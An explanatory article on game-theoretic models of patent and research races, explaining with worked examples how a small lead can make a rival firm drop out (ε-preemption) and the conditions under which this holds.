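# Deterministic research races and the ε-preemption result

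## What is a research race, and when is it deterministic?

A research race is a contest in which firms spend unrecoverable money on research and the first to finish takes all or most of the prize. The standard example is a race for a patent, which goes to one inventor and shuts the others out. Suppose two equally able firms want the same patent, which will take years of research, and one has a week's head start. In some economic models from the early 1980s, that week is enough to keep the second firm from ever starting, so the first does its research alone.

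Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, named this outcome ε-preemption. Mathematicians usually use ε for an arbitrarily small quantity, and here any lead, however small, makes every rival drop out at once. This result is in tension with the common belief that a second firm keeps the first one working hard. Regulators act on that belief. American antitrust agencies challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003, and Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, counts 41 in which they gave effects on innovation as a reason.

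In a research race, the prize is whatever the winner gains by being first, usually the profits from a patent or a temporary monopoly. The contest is a race because a firm that finishes even a day late may earn nothing, however good its work. Research spending cannot be recovered, so a firm deciding whether to go on should count only the costs it has yet to incur. A firm's experience is the research it has accumulated, which determines either its distance from the finishing line or its current chance of making the discovery. The leader has less research left to do than the follower.

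Much of the later argument depends on a further condition, that the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the prize is worth 100 and the research costs 60, a firm alone in the field gains 40. Two identical firms that both persist to the end each have an even chance of winning, so each spends 60 for an expected 50 and loses 10 on average. If both could expect a profit, each would do best to continue whatever the other did, and a lead would not make the rival drop out.

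A research race is deterministic when a given amount of research brings a known amount of progress and everyone knows how much progress is needed to win. Digging a tunnel of known length through known rock would qualify, but looking for a cure for a disease that nobody understands would not.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

If only one firm can profitably do the research, the other has to drop out, and it is not obvious why that should be the follower. The follower could try to scare the leader off by announcing that it will do the research "no matter what". This works only if the threat is credible, and a game with two moves can show why making it credible is difficult.

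Firm A decides first whether to stay in or quit, and firm B sees that decision before making its own. With the numbers above, each firm expects to lose 10 if both stay, a firm that stays alone gains 40, and a firm that quits gets nothing. Before play begins, B announces that it will stay in no matter what A does. If A believes this, A quits, because getting nothing is better than losing 10, and B gains 40. These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan.

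But B never had to carry out its announced threat. Backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, shows that B would not have done so. If A stays in, B must choose between losing 10 and losing nothing, so it quits. A can work this out in advance, so it ignores the announcement, stays in and gains 40. A set of strategies that passes this test is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. Every threat in such an equilibrium would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose.

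In this game A wins because it moves first, and B would win if the order were reversed. A lead plays no part yet. The example only rules out a kind of bluff that would make the whole subject arbitrary if economists allowed it. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that without Selten's requirement, even a follower can preempt a leader by committing itself to a research programme and leaving the leader to face the losses. In their model, firms cannot make such commitments. This is an assumption about the world as well as a rule of reasoning, because a firm that could sign away its right to stop would be making a real threat.

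### Contests in which nobody can be ahead

Most early theories of patent races, including the two described here, did not allow for a lead of any size. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm chooses its research effort once, pays the full cost upfront, and then succeeds at a random time. Success is also random in Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, but each firm pays as it goes until one of them succeeds. When more firms enter, each does less research in Loury's model but works at a faster rate in Lee and Wilde's.

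Both take the chance that a firm has made the discovery by time *t* to be 1 − e^(−*xt*), where *x* is the firm's rate of research. This is the exponential distribution. Its hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery now, given that nobody has yet) is *x*, however long the firm has been researching. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives a short proof that a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of success from further research. If knowledge is measured in units such that *z* units prove insufficient with probability e^(−*z*), then a firm that has *u* units and has found nothing will still have found nothing after *z* more with probability e^(−(*u*+*z*)) / e^(−*u*) = e^(−*z*), which doesn't depend on *u*.

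For example, two firms each research at a rate of 0.1 a year. One has been working for ten years and the other starts today. Each has about a 9.5 per cent chance of making the discovery in the next twelve months if it works alone. Each is equally likely to make it first, and the expected wait until one of them does is five years from today. The first firm's ten years of work give it no advantage, just as a long run of failures does not make a six more likely on the next throw of a die.

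This race is memoryless, meaning that past research does not affect the present chance of success, so no firm can be ahead. Letting firms adjust their effort does not solve this problem. Reinganum (1982) called the earlier models static because each firm chose its effort only once, but in her own model, where firms could adjust continually, equilibrium effort still depended on the date and not on what anyone had learned. Vickers concludes that these are not, strictly speaking, models of races.

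Deterministic models are at the opposite extreme. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) contrasts models in which accumulated knowledge has no strategic consequences with deterministic models, in which the slightest advantage makes the rival drop out. Most real research probably lies somewhere between the two.

### The race as a single bid

The first form of the preemption result comes from one of the models in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980). In this model, a firm that spends more on research finishes sooner, with no luck involved. The race therefore reduces to a single round of bidding, in which the firm that spends most wins and the others still pay what they bid.

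If the firms are identical and bid at the same moment, no pair of fixed bids is stable. Say the prize is worth 100. If one firm bids 30, the other does best to bid slightly more, and the first would then want to go a little higher. Once the bids are near 100, one firm would rather bid nothing. The other would then want to cut its bid to almost nothing, and the first would want to bid again. One solution is a mixed strategy, in which each firm chooses its bid at random with fixed probabilities so that its rival cannot predict it. With two firms, each is equally likely to bid any sum between 0 and 100, and each breaks even on average. Dasgupta and Stiglitz instead let a firm already active in the industry bid first. That firm bids the full value of the prize, and the rest stay away.

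In their 1982 paper *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave a reason why a monopolist should win a new patent over a challenger who can enter the market only by winning it. A monopoly normally earns more than two competing firms combined, so the monopolist has more to lose from the challenger's entry than the challenger has to gain.

Suppose the monopoly is worth 100 and that, if the challenger entered the market, each firm would earn 49. The challenger will spend at most 49 on the patent. The monopolist will spend up to 51, the difference between keeping 100 and falling to 49. If the monopolist moves first and commits 49, the challenger would have to spend more than 49 to win something worth 49 to it, so it spends nothing. The monopolist ends with 51, which is 2 more than if it had let the challenger in. A smaller commitment would have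 failed. If the monopolist had committed only 40, the challenger could have spent 41 and made a profit of 8.

The challenger still stays out even if the gap between 51 and 49 shrinks to a hundredth. This is the "arbitrarily small advantage" that Fudenberg and colleagues had in mind when they credited the two bidding papers with the first version of ε-preemption, though the advantage here lies in how much a firm values the prize, not in how far it has got. The monopolist must spend as much as the challenger would have spent. This means patenting just before the challenger could profitably have done so, so the threat of entry determines the patent date even though nobody enters.

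The result can also fail when several patents would each let the challenger in, a case Vickers analyzes, because the monopolist then has to win all of them. With two such patents in the example, it would have to commit 49 to each, or 98 in all, to protect an advantage worth 51, so it does better to give up. Gilbert, looking back on the result, lists other conditions it requires: the highest spender must win with near certainty, the patent must keep out everyone but the former monopolist with its old technology, and the winner must be unable to sell exclusive rights to the loser.

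Jennifer Reinganum challenged the first of these conditions in 1983. In her model, as in Lee and Wilde's, firms spend money to improve their chance of discovery. Her monopolist is also earning profits from its old product, and the faster it researches, the sooner those profits end. The challenger has no such reason to hold back. When the invention is so good that whoever owns it takes the whole market, the monopolist also loses its extra reason to win, so the challenger spends more and is more likely to win. Reinganum attributed the difference between her result and the earlier one to the assumption of certainty. Gilbert and Newbery replied that she had also changed the order of moves, since her firms chose simultaneously while the monopolist in their model moved first. They gave an example without technological uncertainty in which simultaneous bids made the challenger more likely to win.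 Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, answered that the challenger could just as reasonably move first, because a monopolist may not know that a challenger exists until it invests. Vickers, reviewing the exchange, thought each side was partly right. The wish to prolong existing profits does matter, and the bidding models leave it out, but certainty alone is neither sufficient nor necessary for preemption.

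When each firm makes only one move, there is no good answer to the question of who should move first. If the monopolist in the example bids first, it pays 49. If the challenger bids first, it foresees that the monopolist would top any bid it could afford, so it bids nothing, and the monopolist wins for next to nothing and keeps almost all of the 100. The monopolist therefore does better by going second, which is an awkward result for a model of a race. If the two firms bid at the same time, the problem of unstable bids returns.

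Vickers traced the trouble to the single bid, which he contrasted with a running race. A runner who starts behind may not bother to exert himself, because he expects the leader to respond to any spurt he makes. In a single round of bidding, each firm settles its effort before the contest begins, so the follower never closes the gap and the leader never has to respond. Such a model cannot represent the week's head start in the opening example. A single bid also comes close to allowing what Selten's requirement was meant to rule out, because a firm that fixes its whole research budget at the start has in effect promised to carry on no matter what. To find out whether a small lead deters a rival when both firms can stop, speed up or slow down along the way, economists needed a race with many moves. Fudenberg and colleagues set out to build one, as did Vickers, working with Christopher Harris.

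## Why does a slight lead make the rival give up?

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes a race with many moves that is still small enough to solve by hand. Two firms, A and B, take turns to advance towards a finishing line. On its turn, a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step for 1, or take two steps for 4. The first to reach the line wins a prize worth between 6 and 7, and neither firm gets back what it has spent. If both firms stand still on successive turns, the race ends and nobody wins.

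Taking two steps together costs 4, but taking them one after the other costs only 2. A firm with no rival would therefore take single steps all the way. It would start from up to six steps away, at a total cost of 6, but not from seven. Luck plays no part, and both firms always know how far each has to go, so the race is deterministic. Vijay Krishna suggested it to Osborne as a simplification of a model that Harris and Vickers solved in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Most of their findings also appear in the simpler version.

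### Working back from the finish

Backward induction starts with the positions in which the race is nearly over. Each position is a pair of numbers, with A's remaining steps first and B's second. At (1,1), the firm whose turn it is takes one step and wins. At (2,1), with A to move, A can finish at once with a double step, which costs 4 and leaves it a profit of at least 2. A takes the double step because B would win on its next turn if A took only one. A does the same at (2,2), where a single step would let B finish with a double step. As long as both firms are within two steps of the finish, the firm that moves first wins, even if it is farther away.

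This changes at (2,3), because B can no longer finish in one turn. If A takes a single step, it is one step from the line. Whether B then takes one step or two, it still falls short, and A finishes on its next turn. Anything B spends is wasted, so B stands still. A then takes its last step, having spent 2 in all instead of 4.

B would do no better by moving first. One step would bring the race to (2,2) and two steps to (2,1), and from either position A would finish at once with a double step. So at (2,3) a one-step lead makes B give up, whoever moves first. The same argument applies whenever one firm is within two steps of the finish line and the other is three or more away.

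At (3,3), the firms are level and neither can finish in one turn. If A moves first, its first step brings the race to (2,3), which A wins. A reaches the finish in single steps for a total of 3, and B never moves. If B moves first, B wins in the same way. The first move decides the race here because it turns a tie into a one-step lead.

At (4,4), the first mover, A, has to start with a double step. If A took a single step, B would move next at (3,4) and take two steps to reach (3,2), a position that B wins. The double step costs A 4, and the remaining two single steps cost 2, so A spends 6 and keeps less than 1. The first mover also wins at (3,4) and (4,3), with a single step if it is closer to the finish and a double step if it is not.

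At (3,5), A is two steps nearer. If A moves first, one step takes it to (2,5), from which it wins. If B moves first, it can reach (3,4) with one step or (3,3) with two, but then it is A's turn, and the firm with the move wins from either position, so B stays where it is. The same thing happens whenever one firm is three or four steps away and the other is five or more.

A firm six steps from the finish cannot afford a double step at any point, because it would spend at least 8 in total on a prize worth less than 7. So at (6,5), A can take only a single step, which leads to (5,5) with B to move. B then steps ahead and wins. No firm starts from more than six steps away.

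The table gives the winner from every starting point within six steps of the line. "First" means whichever firm moves first.

| A's steps to go | B has 1 | B has 2 | B has 3 | B has 4 | B has 5 | B has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | First | First | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | First | First | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | First | First | A | A |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | First | A |
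| 6 | B | B | B | B | B | First |

In 26 of the 36 positions, the nearer firm wins whoever moves first. A lead of two steps is always enough. A lead of one step is enough at (2,3), (4,5) and (5,6), but not at (1,2) or (3,4), where the firm behind can still win if it moves first.

In each of these races, only the winner ever moves, and it usually goes at the pace it would have chosen alone. When A moves first, B's presence makes A hurry from only four of the 36 starting points, (2,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (4,4), and then only on its first turn. Osborne regards both features as robust, and the first holds in more general games.

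This differs from the single round of bidding, where a monopolist moving first had to spend as much as its challenger would have. At (3,3) in Osborne's race, the winner spends 3 on a prize worth more than 6, and the loser spends nothing, even though it values the prize equally. Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, finds a similar pattern in several kinds of contest with many moves, where the contestants' total effort often falls well short of the value of the prize.

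### The threat to speed up

B does not try to overtake A, even though A plans to advance in single steps, because A's strategy also covers what it will do if B moves. Suppose that A has taken its first step from (3,3) and B replies with a single step. The race is now at (2,2), and A finishes at once with a double step. A has spent 5 instead of 3 but still makes a profit, while B has lost 1. If B replies with a double step instead, A still finishes at once, and B has lost 4. B can work this out beforehand, so it does not move, and A never has to spend the extra 2.

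This threat passes Selten's test. At (2,2), A can pay 4 for a prize worth at least 6 or stop and get nothing, so it would finish even if it had never announced a plan to do so.

Osborne's race from (4,4) is a harder case. A has paid 4 for its opening double step, and the race stands at (2,4). If B now makes the mistake of taking two steps, A must pay another 4 to win. A would then have paid 8 for a prize worth less than 7, a loss of between 1 and 2. But A has already spent the first 4, so stopping would mean a loss of 4, and A therefore finishes. A firm can credibly threaten an action that would leave it worse off than never entering the race, provided that stopping at that point would be worse still.

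In the earlier example, two firms each spent 60 on a prize of 100 with an even chance of winning. Osborne's race involves no luck, so one firm knows that it will finish second and that every further step is a loss. A small lead is enough if it lets the leader answer every move, because the follower then has no chance of winning.

A threat also works only if the player can afford to carry it out. In an exercise solved in Osborne (2023), *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*, the race starts from (3,3), A moves first, and A's debt may never exceed 3. A loses, even though it would have spent exactly 3 to win without the limit. After its first step, A has only 2 left to spend and can never pay for a double step. B can then take two steps, which brings the race to (2,1). A can answer with one step at most, and B finishes. B has spent 5 and still makes a profit of more than 1, while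 A has lost what it spent. A foresees this and does not move at all, so B reaches the finish line at a cost of 3.

A must therefore be able to spend 5 to win a race that will cost it 3, although it expects never to spend the extra 2. The limit hurts A because it applies to A alone. If B's debt could not exceed 3 either, neither firm could ever take a double step, and A would again win by moving first. A needs enough credit to respond to any move B can afford.

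Leininger (1988), in *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached a similar conclusion about an incumbent and an entrant who compete for a patent in a kind of auction in which they can bid back and forth. The firms' research budgets help determine who wins and how much of the patent's value the winner has to spend on bidding. The entrant can win and make a profit even though the patent is worth less to it than to the incumbent. In the single round of bidding, the firm that valued the patent more always won if it could reply to its rival's bid. Leininger's result suggests that this holds only while that firm can pay for its replies, and he concludes that firms' access to loans affects how a patent system works.

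### Critical distances

Harris and Vickers allowed the two firms to differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future and how much progress they make for a given sum. The firms still take turns, but on each turn a firm can spend any amount, and more spending carries it farther. The race therefore has infinitely many positions and can't be solved by filling in a table square by square. Harris and Vickers instead listed critical distances for each firm.

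The first critical distance is the farthest a firm can be from the finish and still get there in one turn without losing money. The second is the farthest it can be and still finish without a loss if its first move must bring it within the first critical distance. Each later distance is defined in the same way from the one before it. A firm's critical distances depend only on its own prize, costs and patience.

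In Osborne's race, the list is 2, 4, 5, 6. From two steps away, a firm can finish in one turn at a cost of 4. From four away, it can take a double step to get within two of the line and then two single steps, for a total of 6. From five away, it can get within four with a single step and spend a total of 5. From six away, a double step would cost too much, but a single step to five away still leaves it a small profit. The list ends there because seven steps would cost more than the prize is worth.

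These distances divide the track into bands. In Osborne's race, the first band contains the positions one and two steps from the line, the second contains three and four, and five and six each have a band of their own. Harris and Vickers proved that the bands settle who wins:

- If the firms are in bands with different numbers, the firm in the lower-numbered band wins, whoever moves first. It moves just as it would if it had no rival, and the other firm never moves.
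- If the firms are in bands with the same number, the firm that moves first wins. Its first move takes it into the next band down, and from then on it goes at its own pace.
- If both firms are beyond their last critical distance, neither moves.

This matches the table, where the entries marked "First" are exactly those in which the two firms share a band. Harris and Vickers define a firm's safety zone as the pairs of positions from which it wins regardless of who moves first, and trigger zones as the pairs from which the first mover wins. If A's critical distances are C₁, C₂, … and B's are D₁, D₂, …, then A is safe when, for some *n*, its distance is at most Cₙ and B's is greater than Dₙ.

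Vickers proves the result by working backwards from the finishing line. The proof starts with both firms in their first bands and A to move. A can finish now without a loss. If B were going to win, A would do better to finish at once, so A must be the winner. A must also win immediately, because if it left any distance to cover, B could finish on its own move, and the same reasoning would make B the winner.

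In the next case, A is in its first band and B is beyond its own. B cannot finish in one turn without losing money. If it tried to finish in two or more, A would get a turn with both firms in their first bands, and A would finish. B therefore has no profitable way to win, so it spends nothing, and A can take as long as it likes to finish.

If both firms are in their second bands, the firm to move can reach its first band in one turn without losing money overall, because that is how Harris and Vickers defined the second critical distance. Its rival would still be in the second band, and a firm one band nearer is safe, as the previous paragraph showed. If the firm to move waited, its rival would reach safety first, so it moves at once. The same two arguments apply to the third band and every band after it, with "reach safety" in place of "reach the line". Vickers adds that the theorem extends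 easily to more than two firms.

The proof requires the follower to foresee a great deal. A firm in the fourth band gives up because of what would happen if it reached the third, which depends on what would happen in the second, and so on down to a last move that nobody expects to see. The firms must also agree on where the bands lie. Osborne suggests that a firm that did not know its rival's costs might stay active as long as it was optimistic about winning, so both firms could be in the race at once.

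### When turns become short

Trigger zones make the theorem hard to apply. In a trigger zone, whichever firm moves first wins, but real firms do not take turns, so it is not obvious which firm that would be. Harris and Vickers dealt with this by making the turns shorter and shorter.

Suppose a firm that spends at a rate *a* makes progress at a rate *a*^*η*, where *η* is a number between 0 and 1. With *η* = 1/2, a firm must spend four times as much per year to go twice as fast. A firm will never spend more in a single turn than the whole value of the prize, V. If a turn lasts *δ* years, the highest rate at which it would ever spend is therefore V/*δ*, and in that one turn it would cover

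*δ* × (V/*δ*)^*η* = *δ*^(1−*η*) × V^*η*.

No band can be wider than the distance a firm could cover by spending the full value of the prize in one turn. With a prize of 100 and *η* = 1/2, that distance is 10 units when a turn lasts a year, 1 unit when it lasts a hundredth of a year (about four days), and a tenth of a unit when it lasts a little under an hour. As turns get shorter, the trigger zones shrink in both directions until only a boundary line remains, with one firm's safety zone on each side.

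If the two firms differ only in position, that line runs through the points where they are equally far from the finish. Any lead then puts the leader in its safety zone, provided the turns are short enough. This is ε-preemption in a race where both firms can stop, speed up or slow down. The week's head start in the opening example is enough if the leader can respond to its rival within, say, a day, because the follower cannot make up a week in a day. Fudenberg and colleagues find the same outcome in a model where firms move simultaneously and sometimes choose their moves at random, as the delay before each firm sees its rival's move shrinks to zero.

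The trigger zones collapse as turns get shorter only if faster progress costs more per unit of distance. Suppose instead that *η* = 1, so that progress is proportional to spending. A firm that spends V in one turn then covers a distance of V, whether the turn lasts a year or a minute. That is also the greatest distance from which the prize could repay the research. The first band therefore covers the whole race, and shorter turns do not shrink it. Whoever moves first wins from anywhere in the band, because leaving any distance uncovered would let the rival finish. The race is then equivalent to the single round of bidding, with the same problem of who bids first.

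Whether the result applies to a real industry depends largely on how much a firm can speed up research by spending more. If a firm could finish years of research in a week by hiring enough people, a rival's one-month lead would matter little. The result is more plausible where experiments can't be sped up and a second team would mostly hinder the first.

### What counts as being ahead

When firms value the prize differently, being ahead can no longer be defined only as having less research left to do. Another of Osborne's exercises shows why. The prize is still worth between 6 and 7 to A but only between 4 and 5 to B. A's critical distances remain 2, 4, 5 and 6. B's are now 2, 3 and 4, because B can no longer afford an opening double step from four steps away.

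At (4,4), where the first mover used to win, A now wins whoever moves first. At (6,5), B is one step nearer to the finish line and would have won with the larger prize. Now B does not start, because five steps would cost 5, more than the prize is worth to it. But the difference in value does not outweigh every difference in distance, since B still wins at (6,4).

With short turns, the boundary between the two safety zones has a simple formula. Let X and Y be A's and B's distances from the finish, and let V_A and V_B be the prize's value to each firm. Let Ω_A(X) be the value of a free run for A, which is the profit A could expect from distance X if it had no rival. Ω_B(Y) is the corresponding value for B.

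The first step is to find how wide each band is. At the outer edge of a band, a firm can just break even by moving to the inner edge in one turn and having a free run from there. It is therefore willing to spend the whole value of that free run on the one move. With short turns, A's band is *δ*^(1−*η*) × Ω_A(X)^*η* wide, and B's is *δ*^(1−*η*) × Ω_B(Y)^*η*. The boundary runs along the diagonals of the trigger zones, so its slope is the ratio of the two widths, in which the length of the turn cancels:

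dY/dX = (Ω_B(Y) / Ω_A(X))^*η*.

The second step is to find the value of a free run. A firm on its own balances the cost of going faster against the cost of waiting for the prize. If it discounts the future at a rate *r*, Vickers shows that the best it can do from distance X satisfies

Ω(X)^*η* = V^*η* − *k*X, where *k* = (*rη*/(1−*η*))^(1−*η*).

At the finishing line, the free run is worth the full prize. Farther out it is worth less, and beyond a distance of V^*η*/*k* the firm would not set out even if it were alone. If both firms have the same discount rate, *k* is the same for both, and the slope of the boundary becomes

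dY/dX = (V_B^*η* − *k*Y) / (V_A^*η* − *k*X).

The boundary starts from the point where both distances are zero. The solution is a straight line:

Y = (V_B/V_A)^*η* × X.

Substituting this for Y confirms it, because the numerator becomes (V_B/V_A)^*η* times the denominator and the slope is therefore the same everywhere. A wins if B is farther from the finish than the distance given by the line, and B wins if it is nearer.

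If *η* = 1/2 and the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B, then Y = X/2. So if B is 10 units from the finish, A wins from anywhere up to 20 units away. A firm that values the prize four times as much wins from only up to twice as far, because quadrupling its spending doubles its speed.

The formula also shows how much the monopolist's advantage in Gilbert and Newbery's argument matters in a race. The small edge in the earlier example, 51 against 49, was enough to win a single round of bidding, but in a race with *η* = 1/2 it makes up for only about 2% more distance, because the square root of 51/49 is about 1.02. If the challenger is 100 units from the finish, a monopolist 101 units away would win, but one 103 units away would lose.

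The advantage from patience, by contrast, grows with distance from the finish. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both firms and *η* is still 1/2, but A discounts the future at 4 per cent a year and B at 16 per cent. The boundary is then a curve. If B is 1 unit from the finish, A wins only from within about 1.01 units, so its patience hardly helps. If B is 16 units away, A wins from up to 20. An impatient firm loses little by waiting for a prize that is close, but as the distance grows, the value of its free run falls quickly, and so does the amount it would spend on a single move. A straight line solves Vickers's equation only when the two discount rates are equal, although he gives one for this case as well.

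Efficiency is the simplest difference between the firms. A firm that makes twice as much progress as its rival for the same money is in the same position as a firm with the rival's efficiency and half the distance to go.

Vickers thought all of these would tend to favour an established firm over a newcomer. A patent for a new product is worth more to the established firm, which can sell the product through a network it has already paid for, while the newcomer would have to build one. The established firm may also have more experience to draw on, be better at research, or have cheaper access to finance, which would make it more patient. Harris and Vickers concluded that, if their model applies to patent races, potential competition may make little or no difference to an incumbent. The threat of entry then couldn't be relied on to keep a monopolist working hard. In their model, the threat matters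 only if the race starts in a trigger zone, and then only on the first move.

That conclusion assumes that each firm wants to win, but an incumbent monopolist may only want its rival to lose, since it also keeps its market if nobody gets the patent. Vickers analyzed this as a separate kind of race, leaving out discounting and assuming that very low spending brings no progress. The challenger must keep enough money in reserve to reach the finish, so its bands get narrower the farther out they are. The incumbent only has to reach a position from which it could beat the challenger. The challenger then gives up, and both firms stop spending. The incumbent is therefore willing to spend up to the full value of its monopoly on a single move at any distance, so its bands are all equally wide. Suppose that *η* = 1/2, that the two firms have the same amount at stake, and that neither could profit from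 an ordinary race if it started more than 100 units from the finish. In an ordinary race with short turns, a challenger 75 units away would beat any rival that was farther back. When the incumbent only wants to block it, the same challenger gives up unless the incumbent is more than 100 units away. An incumbent can thus deter a challenger that is nearer to the finish, more efficient and keener to win, and the invention may never appear. Vickers could not fully solve the version with discounting, in which the incumbent would pay less to prevent a defeat that was many years away.

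## Does the result need research to be predictable?

In the races that Harris and Vickers analyzed, the follower gives up because it knows that it would lose. Few research projects are that certain, and a firm that starts late sometimes makes the discovery first. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that a follower can give up even when it has a good chance of winning. In the first of their models, discovery is random, and a follower with almost an even chance of winning still drops out at once. Doraszelski lists their paper among the deterministic models, but only one of its three models is deterministic.

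### Getting lucky without getting ahead

Each firm in this model either researches at a fixed speed and a fixed yearly cost or does nothing. Its experience is therefore the time it has spent on research. The hazard rate depends only on experience and rises with it, whereas in a memoryless race it stays the same. If one firm starts a month before the other and neither stops, the first is always more likely to make the discovery in the next day.

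The follower can still win by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish this from leapfrogging, meaning overtaking in experience. In their model, a follower that is a month behind might make the discovery tomorrow, but if nobody does, it will still be a month behind.

Their Proposition 1 states that the follower drops out immediately, however short the head start, and that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. It assumes that one firm alone would profit from the research and that there is no room for two. To write these conditions down, let *V* be the prize, *c* the yearly cost, *r* the discount rate and *μ*(*t*) the hazard rate of a firm that has done *t* years of research. Let *M*(*t*) be the hazard rate added up over those years, so that a firm working alone has still found nothing by then with probability e^(−*M*(*t*)). One firm alone profits if

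∫ e^(−*rt* − *M*(*t*)) × (*μ*(*t*)*V* − *c*) d*t* > 0,

and two firms that start together and persist both lose money if

∫ e^(−*rt* − 2*M*(*t*)) × (*μ*(*t*)*V* − *c*) d*t* < 0,

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The term *μ*(*t*)*V* − *c* is the expected profit per year while the race is still open. It is negative at first, when the hazard rate is low, and positive later. The two conditions differ only by the 2 in the exponent. A rival makes it more likely that the race will be over before a firm reaches its profitable years.

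The proposition also requires that a firm that stops can never come back. Without this requirement, an open-ended race could have other equilibria in which the firms reward and punish each other for past behaviour, even though a pause would only weaken a firm's position. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, kept both the fixed speed and the irreversible stop in a model of firms developing a dangerous technology.

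### A follower with a 45 per cent chance

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and research costs 4 a year. Research cannot produce the discovery in the first year, and after that the hazard rate is 1 a year. There is no discounting. A firm researching alone spends 4 in the first year. It then expects to wait another year, which costs another 4, so its expected profit is 2. If two firms start together and both persist, the expected wait after the first year is only half a year, because either may make the discovery. Each spends 6 on average for an even chance of winning 10, and so expects to lose 1.

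If one firm starts 0.1 year (about five weeks) after the other and both persist, only the leader can make the discovery during the first 0.1 year. The chance that it does is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. In the remaining 90.5 per cent of cases, the two firms have equal chances from then on, so the follower wins about 45 per cent of the time overall.

| If both persist | Leader | Follower |
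|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 55% | 45% |
| Expected winnings | 5.48 | 4.52 |
| Expected spending | 6.19 | 5.79 |
| Expected profit | −0.71 | −1.27 |

The leader and the follower each have too small a chance of winning to cover their costs. The table shows why one of them has to give up, but not why it should be the follower.

That depends on how each firm's expected profit from continuing changes during the first year. Neither firm can make the discovery in that time, so every tenth of a year reduces a firm's remaining costs by 0.4 and raises its expected profit by the same amount. If the follower never quit, the leader would start with an expected loss of 0.71 and break even by about year 0.18. After that, the leader stays in whatever the follower does. The follower starts at year 0.1 with an expected loss of 1.27 and wouldn't break even until about year 0.42.

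Suppose both firms are still at work at year 0.18. The follower now has a rival that will never quit, and it would lose another 0.95 on average by carrying on, so it quits.

At year 0.1, when the follower has to decide whether to enter, the leader is not yet committed. It would still lose money if both firms persisted, so the follower might hope to make it quit. But the leader can work out that the follower will quit by year 0.18. The leader stays because it needs to last only about four more weeks before it is the only firm in the race, and it expects a profit of 2.4 from year 0.1 onwards. The follower can work this out too, so it never enters.

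A shorter lead gives the same result by a narrower margin. A follower one day behind would win 49.9 per cent of the time if both firms persisted. The leader is committed after about 90.5 days, and the follower would break even after about 93. By day 90.5, the follower's expected loss from carrying on is less than 0.03, on a prize of 10. That loss is enough to make it quit then, and because it expects to quit, it doesn't start. To reason this way in practice, a firm would have to know its rival's starting date almost to the day, and the costs and hazard rates very precisely.

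### The break-even curve

Fudenberg and colleagues make the general argument with a curve showing how much experience a firm needs to break even, for each level of experience its rival might have, if both persist until one makes the discovery. In the example, a firm needs about 0.15 years of experience against a rival with none, 0.25 against a rival with 0.25, and 0.44 against a rival with a year or more.

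The curve rises more slowly than the rival's experience. A firm exactly at its break-even level must still be in its loss-making years, because otherwise it would expect a profit. If both firms do another day of research without success, that firm has one fewer day of losses ahead, so it is now above its break-even level. Two firms that keep going will therefore both cross the curve eventually, and the one with more experience will cross it first.

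The formal proof is by contradiction. Suppose the leader might quit at some date, even with only a small probability. A firm with enough experience makes a profit against any rival, so there must be a last such date, after which the leader is certain to stay.

The follower then has to choose between quitting by that date and staying until the discovery. Staying for a while and quitting later makes no sense against a rival that will not leave, because the losses come first. If the follower stays, it must have reached its break-even level. But then the leader, with more experience and a weaker rival, must already be above its own level and would have no reason to quit on that date. So the follower quits. The leader would then not have quit just before it got the race to itself, so the supposed last date cannot exist and the leader never quits. Because there is no room for two, the follower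 never starts.

This proof assumes that the hazard rate rises continuously, but in the example it jumps from 0 to 1. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a somewhat longer proof does not need this assumption.

### When there is room for two

In the example, a firm researching alone breaks even with a prize of 8, and two firms that start together break even with a prize of 12. ε-preemption occurs between those values. Below 8 nobody does the research, and above 12 two firms that are nearly level will both stay in the race.

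With a prize of 14, a follower 0.1 year behind expects to make 0.54 if both persist, and the leader expects to make 1.48, so they race until one makes the discovery.

A large enough lead still preempts entry, but a lead of one day is no longer enough. With the same prize of 14, a follower more than about three months behind would expect a loss. The leader would stay in the race because it would make a profit even if the follower persisted, so the follower stays out.

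The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the prize when the firms are close together. If the follower is one day behind, a prize of 11.9 produces no race, while a prize of 12.1 produces one that lasts until the discovery. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would have to estimate, to within about 2 per cent, the value of an invention that does not yet exist.

### Research that a firm can scale down

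It also matters that a firm in this model must spend either 4 a year or nothing. In Doraszelski's model, firms choose their effort freely. The hazard rate rises with a firm's current effort and accumulated knowledge, so a firm can be ahead, as in Proposition 1. But a very small effort costs almost nothing, so a firm with poor prospects can cut back its research without giving it up.

Doraszelski solved the model by computer for several hundred combinations of costs, prizes and other parameters, with the hazard rate rising in proportion to knowledge. Apart from a few cases discarded for numerical errors, the follower always spent more than the leader, and the gap between them narrowed. The leader could spend less because the knowledge it already had might still produce the discovery. In one simulation, the follower started with no knowledge against a rival with a large stock, and had about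 a 28 per cent chance of winning. It stayed in the race, although a follower with a 45 per cent chance drops out in the example above.

The follower in Doraszelski's model doesn't overtake the leader in knowledge, so leapfrogging cannot explain why it stays in the race. It stays because two firms can always coexist if one can work on a small enough scale. A rising hazard rate and a secure lead are therefore not enough for ε-preemption. That result fits research with a high minimum cost, such as a large clinical trial, better than projects that a few people can continue alongside other work.

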